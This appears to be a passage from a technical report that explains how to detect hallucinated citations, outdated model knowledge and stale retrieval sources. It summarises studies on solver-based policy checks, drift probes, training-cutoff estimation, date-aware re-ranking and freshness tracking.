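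The best-known count of invented material in court filings comes from a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 cases in November 2026. The number per quarter fell during the year, from 462 to 435 and then 376, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. The database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*), so the total is a minimum that leaves out filings nobody caught.

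Finding a case in the index proves only that it exists. A later court may have overturned it, and lawyers use a separate tool called a citator to check for this. The case may also not support the point it is cited for. In one filing, a lawyer cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real decision, for a quotation that does not appear in it.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether language models can tell if a cited case or page supports a legal passage when they are given the text of both. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when Verma replaced the citation with an unrelated case. When Verma changed only the page number, so that it pointed elsewhere in the same case, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions. They tended to accept a wrong page because it was on the right topic. Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the fewest false alarms, wrongly flagged 4% of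 valid citations in court opinions but caught only 37% of the wrong pages. Some of these misses may be labeling errors in the test, because legal analysts agreed with its labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

### Rules and sums

A calculator can check any sum that an answer states in full. If a chatbot writes that 203 representatives and 50 senators make 243 members, a program can extract the numbers, add them and flag the total. But "203 representatives and 40 senators make 243 members" would pass, because the addition is right even though the number of senators is wrong.

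Automated Reasoning checks, a service on Amazon's Bedrock platform, extend this idea to written rules, such as a refund policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

1. A language model translates the policy into variables, such as "is it low season?", and logical rules that connect them.
2. People can review the rules, test them and correct them.
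3. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, using the same variables.
4. If the three translations agree, a solver (a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true) tests the conclusion against the rules.

The answer is valid if the rules and premises guarantee the conclusion, and invalid if they rule it out. If they allow it but don't guarantee it, the result is "satisfiable". There are separate results for premises that contradict the policy and for text that the models can't translate consistently.

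In An and colleagues' example, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits that cost $0.60 per dollar of value, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no.

Without credits, the chatbot is right. The fee is $37.50, which falls to $22.50 after the discount, rises to $32.50 with the processing fee and comes to $35.75 with tax. With credits, the discount is smaller and the fee is $38.13 before tax, but the visitor can cover $15 of that with credits that cost $9. This brings the total with tax down to $35.34. The solver found this combination and returned "satisfiable". Two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer when asked to judge it directly.

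The solver's logic is exact, so errors come mainly from the translations on either side of it. When the service translated an airline's refund policy, it turned a general statement into an absolute rule that passengers who didn't travel get no refund, and missed that later exceptions, such as for passengers denied boarding, override this rule. It then rejected a correct answer about denied boarding. A translation can also leave something out. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" may pass if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

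AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the figure. Neither announcement describes the test behind it. The closest published result is in An and colleagues' paper, where the service reached 99.4% on a measure they call soundness:

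*Soundness* = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions

They tested 563 answers three times each, using policies that nobody had reviewed after translation.

| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Incorrect answers | 10 | 548 |

The service made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. A system that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. The service's accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. If every verdict other than "valid" counts as a flag, it flagged 98% of the incorrect answers and 85% of the correct ones.

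An and colleagues defend the tradeoff for regulated businesses, where a wrong approval does more harm than a delay. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a judge with extended reasoning, approved 55% of the correct answers but also 9% of the incorrect ones, compared with 2% for Amazon's service. After people spent several hours reviewing the translated rules for the airline's policy, the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. That test had only 18 incorrect answers, too few to establish that the rate of wrong approvals is close to zero.

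The service returns its findings to the customer's application rather than blocking answers itself, and the application can use them to ask the chatbot for a revision. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers judged valid from 9% to 46%. The same service made those judgments, so if it had mistranslated a rule, it would have steered the revisions toward the same mistake. Each check took 5 to 15 seconds on average.

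## Telling whether a remembered fact has changed

A language model can name a former governor as confidently as the current one, so its confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is out of date. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, also fails because the model tends to give the same old name every time.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, measured how often a model's uncertainty fails to reveal an outdated answer. They looked at answers that named someone who had left a post before the model's training cutoff, where the post had changed hands again since. Flagging answers with entropy above the 80th percentile missed 55% of these answers, and 31% of them had lower entropy than the median correct answer. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, measured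 the uncertainty of 11 models on 400 questions, half of which had answers that can change. Uncertainty correlated only weakly with whether the answer can change (0.17 to 0.35).

A checker can instead estimate the chance that a fact has changed. This requires knowing how often facts of that kind change and when the model's knowledge ends.

### How soon an answer is likely to change

Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes by the expected time until the answer first changes. The classes run from "within an hour" through days, weeks, months and years to "never". For example, the US president typically changes every few years, while the chemical symbol for gold never changes.

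A second label records whether the answer's rate of change is steady. The answer to "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" can change within hours during the Games but stays fixed between Games. Piryani and colleagues call such questions non-stationary, and 1,121 of their questions have this label.

The labels came mostly from language models. Llama 3.3 classified each question 13 times, and the most frequent class became the label. Three other models voted on whether the rate was steady, but if Llama's 13 answers varied, the question counted as non-stationary regardless of the vote. Some questions may have that label only because Llama's answers were inconsistent. Graduate students who checked 240 questions agreed with 76% of the time classes and 78% of the stationarity labels. They also saw a short passage written to suggest the right class, so agreement might be lower without it.

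Models did much worse without such a passage. The best of six, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, chose the exact class for 52% of questions and the exact or a neighboring class for 79%. It also adapted poorly to circumstances. When the researchers gave it two passages that called for different classes, it was right on the first for 47% of questions and on the second for 45%, but on both for only 15%. If its two answers were independent, both would be right 21% of the time, so the model seems to give the same class even when the passage changes.

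A simpler approach is to ask only whether an answer can change. Pletenev and colleagues trained a small classifier for this on 3,487 questions in seven languages. It reached an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4.1. But knowing that an answer can change doesn't help much in telling whether a given answer is wrong. On six sets of questions, the classifier's score predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52, which is no better than guessing. This may be partly because those sets have old answer keys, which can count an outdated answer as correct.

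### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

Developers often publish a training cutoff, but the date is only approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may contain information about events from a few months after its stated cutoff, and that only its release date is a firm upper limit on how recent that information can be.

An outsider can estimate a model's cutoff by asking it about dated events. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions for *LLMLagBench* about news from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could reliably have answered beforehand, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer. An algorithm then put the scores in date order and looked for sudden drops in their average. It chose the break dates that left the least variation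 within each period, with a penalty for each extra break to avoid splitting the series at random fluctuations.

| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Breaks in its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
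| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

Asking the model for its cutoff was clearly the worst method for three of these four models. The breaks are also hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions after its last break, and a model trained to decline questions about recent events will appear to lack information about them even if its training data included it.

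Of the 35 models, 18 had a break in January or February 2023, including models from Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral and Moonshot. This makes it doubtful that an early break, such as Claude's in February 2023, marks the end of one phase of training, as Pęzik and colleagues suggest it may. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in web data that many developers use, would better explain the shared timing.

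The measured cutoff also depends on the subject. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated US financial facts, such as monthly inflation and share prices. GPT-5's accuracy dropped after the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing after mid-2021, more than two years before the last break in its accuracy on news questions. A single cutoff for Llama would therefore make its financial knowledge look much more current than it is.

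The same study asked models whether they knew each value. GPT-5 never claimed to know a value from after its measured cutoff, while Llama-3.3-70B claimed to know 22% of such values. But GPT-5 also denied knowing 46% of the values from before its cutoff, even though it chose the right answer for three-quarters of those.

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. It gave models a date and asked how the market had moved afterwards, 20 times for each month. A model's measured cutoff was the last month for which more than 10% of replies recalled an outcome. Of seven models with official cutoffs, five had measured cutoffs three to eight months earlier, one matched, and one was a month later. GPT-5.5's measured cutoff, for example, was June 2025, while its official one was December 2025. The measured cutoff can also be later than public information suggests. *Re-Search*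 (2026) cites Jia's estimate of July 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose developer had mentioned data collected up to about May 2025.

With an open model, researchers can also compare how well it predicts versions of the same Wikipedia articles from different months. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) treats the month whose versions the model predicts best as the model's effective cutoff. The paper also tested small models with a cutoff around 2023 on recurring facts and found that some of their answers were correct only for earlier years. A good estimate of the cutoff therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are current up to that date.

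### Five kinds of answer

Elbadry and colleagues tried to detect changed facts from inside the model. They built a dataset of 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database that records when people and organizations held a position. The facts covered heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organizations and owners. Each question named a year between 2010 and 2026, and the researchers kept only years in which one holder served throughout.

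In the notation used earlier, where *a(q, t)* is the right answer to *q* on date *t*, a fact has drifted for a model with cutoff τ if

*a(q, τ)* ≠ *a(q, now)*

Here "now" means April 2026, the date of the Wikidata copy. It doesn't matter whether the model ever learned the earlier answer. In practice, the labeling program marked a question as drifted if the holder in the year asked about had taken over after the cutoff.

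Combining this label with the model's answer gave five main states. The examples come from Llama-2-7B, with a cutoff of September 2022.

| State | Has the fact drifted? | The model names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Bank of England, 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | A wrong holder who left before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba (should be Sharp) |
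| Stale recall | Yes | A holder who left before the cutoff | Coach of PSG, 2026: Tuchel (should be Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf (should be Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody in the recorded history | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić (should be Jelavić) |

Stale recall and obsolete-current answers are both outdated claims. An answer labeled a confabulation is usually fabricated, but it could name a real former holder whom Wikidata omits or whose name the matching program failed to recognize.

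### The drift probe

Elbadry and colleagues used a linear probe to detect drift from the model's hidden state at the first meaningful token of the answer. They trained one probe for each of six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. The training loss penalized large weights so that the probe would rely on few of the numbers in the hidden state. All questions about a given fact went into either the training set or the test set, so the probe couldn't score well by memorizing which facts had changed.

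A probe could also do well just by separating questions about early years from questions about late ones. With a cutoff of September 2022, the answer to a question about 2014 can't have changed, because whoever held the post in 2014 took over before the cutoff. The researchers therefore trained and tested the main probes only on questions about years after each model's cutoff year. This lowered the AUROC from 0.94–0.98 to 0.80–0.93 (mean 0.87).

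On the same questions, methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency had mean AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56. Semantic entropy scored 0.54, and SAPLMA, a probe trained to recognize false statements, scored 0.55. None of these methods was built to predict drift. The facts were also so obscure that the models got most answers wrong even when nothing had changed. Across the full dataset, correct answers about unchanged facts made up only 7% to 22% of each model's output. When a model guesses about both changed and unchanged facts, its uncertainty can't separate them, so the gap might be smaller on better-known facts.

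A more direct test compared stale recalls with anachronisms. Both name a former holder, so a probe that detected only old names would score them alike. In all six models, the average score was positive for stale recalls and negative for anachronisms. A second probe separated stale recalls from confabulations with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99, although one model produced only 18 stale recalls.

Elbadry and colleagues also argue that models represent drift separately from correctness and uncertainty, because the weights of the three probes point in nearly perpendicular directions. This is weak evidence on its own, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The probes' scores are more informative. Drift scores had correlations of at most 0.12 in absolute value with correctness scores and 0.20 with uncertainty scores, so the drift probe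 seems to pick up something that the other two miss.

### Predicting change from history alone

Some posts change hands more often than others, and a detector can use this without looking inside the model. Elbadry and colleagues tested a formula that assumes a constant rate of change:

*s* = 1 − exp(−rate × years since cutoff)

A fact's rate of change is the number of times it changed before the cutoff divided by the number of years on record. If an office changes holders every eight years, the rate is 0.125 per year, and the estimated chance of a change within two years after the cutoff is 1 − exp(−0.25), or 0.22. If the office changes holders every two years, the rate is 0.5 per year, and the estimated chance over the same two years is 1 − exp(−1), or 0.63.

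The formula had an AUROC of 0.71 on facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, which made up 92% of the questions. This was well above every method based on doubt but below the drift probe's 0.91 on the same questions. On the other 8%, the formula scores every fact zero, so it can't rank them, while the probe had an AUROC of 0.78.

A constant rate is a crude assumption for offices with fixed terms. Four months after a September 2022 cutoff, the formula gives a 4% chance that an office with eight-year tenures has a new holder. But Pennsylvania was certain to have a new governor in January 2023, because Tom Wolf could not serve a third consecutive term. A checker that also used election dates and term limits would do better. Without a history, a checker could take a rate from Piryani and colleagues' classes, though models often assign the wrong class and the rate may not be constant.

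### Two models, one prompt

The probe might have learned patterns similar to this formula, such as which relations change often and how far the year in the question is from the cutoff. To test this, Elbadry and colleagues gave identical prompts to pairs of models with different cutoffs. They chose facts that had changed between the two cutoffs, so each fact had drifted for the model with the earlier cutoff but not for the other. The probe on the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score with a probability of 0.975 to 0.998, depending on the pair.

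The wording of the question can't explain the difference by itself, but the result is weaker than it looks because each model had its own probe, trained with labels based on that model's cutoff. Each probe could have learned how late a year must be to suggest drift. The history formula would usually pass the same test, since more time has passed since the earlier cutoff. The best evidence against this explanation is a pair of models with cutoffs only three months apart, where the probability was still 0.992 on 128 questions.

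Some test questions may also have overlapped with the training data. One pair shared 985 test questions, but only a fifth of the dataset, about 700 questions, was set aside for testing. If the rest came from facts used to train the probes, some of the agreement could be memorization. The AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.93 on held-out facts are therefore better evidence of what the probe can do.

### Old answers about changes before the cutoff

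The drift probe is not designed to catch every outdated answer. If a post got a new holder before the cutoff and the model still names the previous one, the fact hasn't drifted, so the probe will tend to give it a low score. In five of the six models, anachronisms outnumbered stale recalls and obsolete-current answers combined (335 to 157 for Llama-3.1). Some anachronisms were not outdated answers, because they named a person who took the post only after the year in question.

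In some of these cases, the model has learned the new answer but still gives the old one a higher probability. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 8,746 changes of officeholder. It kept only the changes where a model gave the newer name a reasonable probability when the question included a date. Without the date, the models gave the older name a higher probability in 4% to 10% of these cases. Adding a phrase such as "As of 2024" restored the newer name in 61% to 81% of those.

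The preference for old answers can be much stronger after a change that affects many facts at once. In July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) identified 20 models that had information about the reform and asked them which province various old addresses were in. For 14 of the models, at most 11% of answers gave only the new province. The old addresses may have encouraged old answers, but the models often did better when the question included a date, which raised that share to as much as 100%.

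The position of the date also mattered. Many chatbots receive the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In a follow-up test with 80 addresses, when the date was in the system prompt and the models answered without reasoning first, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. When reasoning was on and the question itself included an "as of" date, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

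Putting the date in the question is therefore an easy first step, but it helps only if the model has learned the new fact. Hossain and colleagues also trained a probe to detect when a model had learned both answers but favored the old one. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66, so a system can't reliably identify these cases and would have to add the date to every question that might need it.

### Choosing which questions to look up

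Looking up every answer is slow and costly, so a system may have to choose which ones to check. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that could check only 20% of questions. Each method ranked the questions, and the system checked the top 20%.

| Method of choosing | Share of outdated answers found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Probe trained on correctness | 29% |
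| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| History formula | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

If 100 of 1,000 answers were outdated, using the drift probe to choose 200 answers to look up would find 63 of them, compared with 49 using the history formula. The simulation assumed that every lookup returned the correct answer. Real searches sometimes fail, so a real system would correct fewer. The probe's advantage also depended on whether the fact had changed before the cutoff. For facts that had not changed, the probe found 48% of outdated answers, only slightly more than the 44% found using first-token entropy.

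A separate test used four models and counted only errors where the model named a real past or present holder. With the same budget, the drift probe found 66% of these errors on average, compared with 34% for the best of nine other methods. The lead varied a lot by model. On Llama-3.1, the drift probe found 54% and a correctness probe found 46%, a difference within the margin of error.

The history formula needs only a dated record and an estimate of the cutoff, so outsiders can use it with closed models. The drift probe needs the model's hidden states and dated facts to train on, but not an exact cutoff. When the researchers treated the cutoff as uncertain by a year in either direction and dropped training facts whose labels became ambiguous, the average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.84. That margin would cover Llama-3.1-8B, for which Pęzik and colleagues measured a cutoff nine months before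 the stated one, but not a gap as large as Llama-3.3-70B's on financial facts.

Those figures come from an extended dataset with 18 relations, including honors and corporate structure. When trained on 17 relations and tested on the one left out, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.82. Training on the original four and testing on the 14 new ones gave 0.79. The probe therefore transfers to other kinds of officeholder or owner, but nobody has shown that it works for changes in laws, medical guidelines or software, or in models with more than 9 billion parameters.

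The probe also performs worse on facts that people seldom write about. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often each fact's holders appeared near a date or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.78 for the quarter with the fewest. Models also know less about these subjects, so the probe is least reliable where a model most needs checking. On the dated facts tested in *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025), models averaged 80% for heads of state, 56% for companies and 26% for other organizations.

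A probe can correctly flag "Tom Wolf" as outdated without supplying the new answer. The system still has to find a source that names Josh Shapiro, and the first page it finds may be as old as the model's training data.

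## Telling whether a source has gone out of date

A web search returns old pages along with new ones. Search engines that count links from other sites as a sign of quality tend to favor the old ones, which have had longer to collect links.

### Old pages in search results

In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often a search returns outdated pages and how those pages affect answers. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to find sentences where a fact had changed. A language model turned each change into a question with a current and an outdated answer. For example, the Master of the Horse, a post in the British royal household, changed from Lord de Mauley to Lord Ashton of Hyde. The benchmark has 96,124 questions, and its search engine holds both old and new versions of the articles. When the engine ignored dates, a current version appeared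 in the top five results for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%.

Many systems then use a re-ranker, a model that reorders the search results before the chatbot reads them. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on questions about facts that had changed. Each question came with one passage that gave the current answer and 50 that did not, all labeled with their dates. Of the wrong passages that re-rankers placed above the right one, 84% to 98% were outdated, and the rest were current but lacked the answer. The share would also be high if most of the 50 wrong passages were outdated. The re-ranker with the best average score got 66 out of 100 when the question contained words such as "most recent" and 59 when only the present tense implied that the question was about the current answer.

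### What one outdated passage does to an answer

Ouyang and colleagues then gave models different pairs of passages, along with the current date and the date each passage was last modified. The prompt instructed the models to use the most up-to-date information or answer "Unsure". The table shows the shares of correct and wrong answers, and the rest were "Unsure".

| Passages supplied | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
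|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% correct, 29% wrong | 4% correct, 15% wrong | 1% correct, 2% wrong |
| One current, one irrelevant | 93% correct, 4% wrong | 90% correct, 5% wrong | 80% correct, 4% wrong |
| One current, one outdated | 83% correct, 10% wrong | 68% correct, 17% wrong | 56% correct, 22% wrong |
| One outdated, one irrelevant | 12% correct, 83% wrong | 11% correct, 80% wrong | 8% correct, 71% wrong |

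The models' answers mostly expressed uncertainty when they were given no passages, but were mostly wrong when they were given only an outdated passage and an irrelevant one. A search that finds nothing is therefore safer than one that finds only old pages.

The order of the passages also affected accuracy, and the better order depended on the model. Llama-3.1-70B answered 90% of questions correctly when the current passage came first and 75% when it came last, while Qwen2.5-7B answered 42% and 70% correctly. A developer who sorts passages by date therefore has to test which order works better for the model.

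These models date from 2024. The outdated passages were also earlier versions of the same articles, often differing from the current ones by a single name or number. Outdated pages on the open web vary more and may contain other clues to their age.

### Old documents against correct memory

An outdated document can also turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases where official advice or rules had been reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies. They counted an answer as poisoned only if the model was right without the document and wrong with it.

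When the prompt simply presented the old advice with its year, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 37%. In the other three fields, the rates were 15% to 17% for Llama and 29% to 44% for Qwen. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised the medical rates to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers, apparently under the same instruction.

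The rates without the instruction are better evidence of misplaced trust, since a model given the instruction may only be following it. But developers often give similar instructions to keep answers grounded, so the higher rates with the instruction matter in practice too. Each "document" was just a year and a short recommendation, without the context of a real page.

Ahmed and colleagues next tested whether models could tell when a document had stopped applying. For each of 50 reversals, they showed every model a document from before the change and asked the question with two dates, one before the change and one after. The score is the share of responses giving the old answer when the date was before the change, minus that share when the date was after it. A model that always switched at the right time would score 1, and one that ignored the date would score 0.

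| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, a model has to know when the advice changed, so the low scores partly reflect missing knowledge. When the prompt included the date the advice ended, the task was mostly to compare two dates, and the large models did this almost perfectly. A retrieval system that records when a rule ended can therefore help a large model much more than one that records only when a page was written.

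Asking a model whether a document is outdated is less reliable. Llama-3.1-8B labeled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Of 53 questions the model had answered correctly without a document, it failed to give the current answer to 35 when it was given outdated advice and told to follow it, even though it had labeled the same advice superseded in a separate prompt.

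### Tracking freshness

Freshness tracking means recording when facts and sources were last valid and acting on that record. A retrieval system or checker can do this in five steps:

1. Store three dates for each document: when it was published, when a program last checked it, and when its main facts took effect. Add an end date if a later source supplies one.
2. Give each kind of fact an expiry period, such as a day for a share price and a few months for an officeholder. A date of birth needs none.
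3. When a document expires, fetch it again and look for newer sources. If neither confirms the fact, lower the document's rank.
4. Discard stored answers when a document they rely on changes.
5. Show the reader an "as of" date with each answer.

The history formula for predicting change can also set an expiry period. If the operator accepts a probability *p* that a fact has changed since the last check, then

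*Expiry period* = −ln(1 − *p*) / *rate*

A 5% risk gives an expiry period of about five months for an office that changes hands every eight years, and about five weeks for one that changes hands every two years. If the date of a change is known in advance, the system should use that date instead.

Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, used the edit histories of 107 Wikipedia articles to estimate how long different parts of an article last before they change. The median lifetime was 43 days for the opening sentence, 93 days for a section summary and ten years for an entry in the box of key facts. But the study counted a large enough change of wording as a new value, so the shorter lifetimes partly measure how often editors rewrite sentences.

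Karhade also tested how expiry periods affect search, using an artificial database of facts that changed at different rates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ranking score was 0.27 when the search ignored age, 0.015 when every fact lost value at the same rate, and 0.26 when the rate varied by kind of fact, setting and subject. Using a single rate made the ranking much worse. Varying the rate reversed almost all of the loss but, on this measure, was no better than ignoring age.

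A chatbot service may save its answers to common questions so that it doesn't have to generate them again, but a saved answer can go out of date when its source changes. To catch this, the service can store a fingerprint of each source, a short code computed from the text, and discard the answer if a later fetch gives a different code. Most edits don't change any facts, however, so a service that discards answers after every edit will mostly regenerate answers that were still correct. Ouyang and colleagues' filters kept only 4% of 3.7 million edited sentence pairs as factual changes, although the filters also removed edits that only added or deleted text.

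A fingerprint also misses changes reported elsewhere. If a stored answer naming Wolf relies on a 2021 web page that nobody edits, the fingerprint stays the same even after other sites report that Josh Shapiro has taken office, so each stored answer also needs an expiry date.

### What each date can get wrong

| Date | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Published or updated | When the publisher released or last edited the page | Fixing a typo can make an old page look new |
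| Last checked | When a program last fetched the page | A page that nobody maintains can pass every check |
| Valid from | When a fact took effect | It doesn't show whether the fact still holds |
| Valid until | When a fact stopped holding | The publisher may not know it in advance or add it later |

A single set of dates can also be wrong for part of a page. A 2021 state web page may be out of date about the governor but still right about the number of senators. Some old records stay correct permanently. In Karhade's example, a cancer patient's genetic mutation, recorded in 2021, still matters for treatment in 2025, while a scan from 2023 no longer shows the current state of the disease.

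Publishers have a reason to change dates, because search engines often reward pages that look fresh. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether false dates also influence language models used as re-rankers. Seven models from 2023 and 2024 ranked 100 passages, which were then given invented dates one year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last. When the models ranked the passages again, the average date in the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years later, and one passage moved 95 places.

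The effect was modest, since completely reversing the list would have moved the average by 90 years. The design may also exaggerate the effect. The top ten passages started with the oldest dates, so any reshuffling that brought in other passages would make the top ten newer on average, even if the model ignored the dates. In a separate test with pairs of equally relevant passages, adding an old date to the preferred passage and a new date to the other reversed up to 25% of choices on average.

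### Ranking two pages by age

Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses a simple formula to combine relevance with age:

*Score* = α × *relevance* + (1 − α) × 0.5^(*age* / *h*)

The half-life *h* is the time it takes for a page's freshness to fall by half, and α is the weight given to relevance. Grofsky's defaults are α = 0.7 and *h* = 14 days. Grofsky measures relevance by similarity of meaning, but a search engine could also take links into account.

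Suppose someone asks who governs Pennsylvania. A heavily linked page from five years ago names Wolf and has a relevance of 0.90. A page from 70 days ago names Shapiro, has few links and has a relevance of 0.75.

| Page | No age penalty | Half-life of 14 days | Half-life of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old page, naming Wolf | **0.90** | **0.63** | 0.64 |
| New page, naming Shapiro | 0.75 | 0.53 | **0.79** |

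With a half-life of one year, the old page keeps 3% of its freshness and the new page keeps 88%, so the new page ranks first. With a half-life of 14 days, the new page keeps only 3%, and the old page still ranks first. A half-life that is too short can therefore fail to distinguish a recent page from a very old one.

Now suppose the question is how many members the General Assembly has. The old page correctly lists 203 representatives and 50 senators, and the new one is a news story that mentions only the "203 members" of the House. If their relevance scores are again 0.90 and 0.75, the one-year penalty puts the news story first. A checker that reads only the top result could then approve the sample answer's false claim that the whole legislature has 203 members.

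Some systems multiply relevance by freshness instead of adding the two. *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) recommends this for questions where recent information matters most, because multiplication penalizes old pages more heavily. With a one-year half-life, the five-year-old page would score only 0.03 and rank below a new page with a relevance of 0.05, even if the old page were the only one with the right answer.

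Tests show the same tradeoff. In Ouyang and colleagues' search engine, an age penalty reduced the share of questions with an outdated article in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current article from 87% to 70%. On FRESCO, adding a recency score raised the ranking score from 62 to 78 for facts that had changed. On a separate set of questions with unchanging answers, it lowered the ranking score from 61 to 40. The dates in that set were random, so giving them any weight could only add noise.

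Letting the re-ranker decide when dates matter worked better. An, Lee and colleagues searched automatically for good instructions for a language-model re-ranker. One instruction raised the score on changed facts to 79, while the score on unchanging facts fell only to 59. A system could also apply an age penalty only for questions whose answers can change, but it would have to identify those questions correctly.

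An age penalty can't help if the first search misses the new page. Grofsky tested five queries on 4,500 reports of software vulnerabilities. For four of them, the newest relevant report was not among the 50 most similar results, so reordering those results could not have brought it to the top. When the formula ranked all the reports, the newest relevant one reached the top ten for two queries with the default settings and for three with more weight on recency, but the share of relevant reports in the top ten fell from 84% to 76% and 68%, respectively. Five queries are too few for precise rates, but enough to show that the first search needs to use dates too.

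The dates also have to be right. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that gave equal weight to similarity and recency, with a small bonus for text about replacing earlier advice. With correct dates, the re-ranker reduced poisoning in medicine and law by 5 to 10 percentage points, but poisoning still affected 53% to 61% of answers. With dates missing, the re-ranker made little difference. With wrong dates, it never selected the current document.

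### Whether live search keeps chatbots current

A July 2026 test gives a rough idea of how up to date chatbots' answers are. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* tested 15 chatbots, on their default settings, with 50 questions in German and English. Forty-four questions were about facts that had recently changed, such as prices, laws and officeholders, and the other six were controls whose answers had not changed. Of the 1,320 answers about changed facts, 242 (18%) were outdated or wrong. All 195 answers to control questions, including some from a repeat run, were correct.

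The author calls the counts "directional, not lab-grade" because one person scored what each chatbot displayed. The total also includes a few answers that were never true, such as a German tax allowance that matched neither the current nor the previous year's figure. But the differences between products are too large for a few scoring mistakes to explain. Out of 100 answers each, Claude gave none that were outdated or wrong, ChatGPT gave 8, Gemini 16, Google's AI Mode 20, Perplexity 21 and Copilot 52.

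Search Engine World concludes that chatbots that visibly searched for every question stayed current and those that relied on stored knowledge did not. But in its test, Copilot visibly searched the web and still did worst. The test also didn't compare the same chatbot with search on and off, so it can't separate the effect of searching from differences in the models, the search engines or the way each product chooses its sources.

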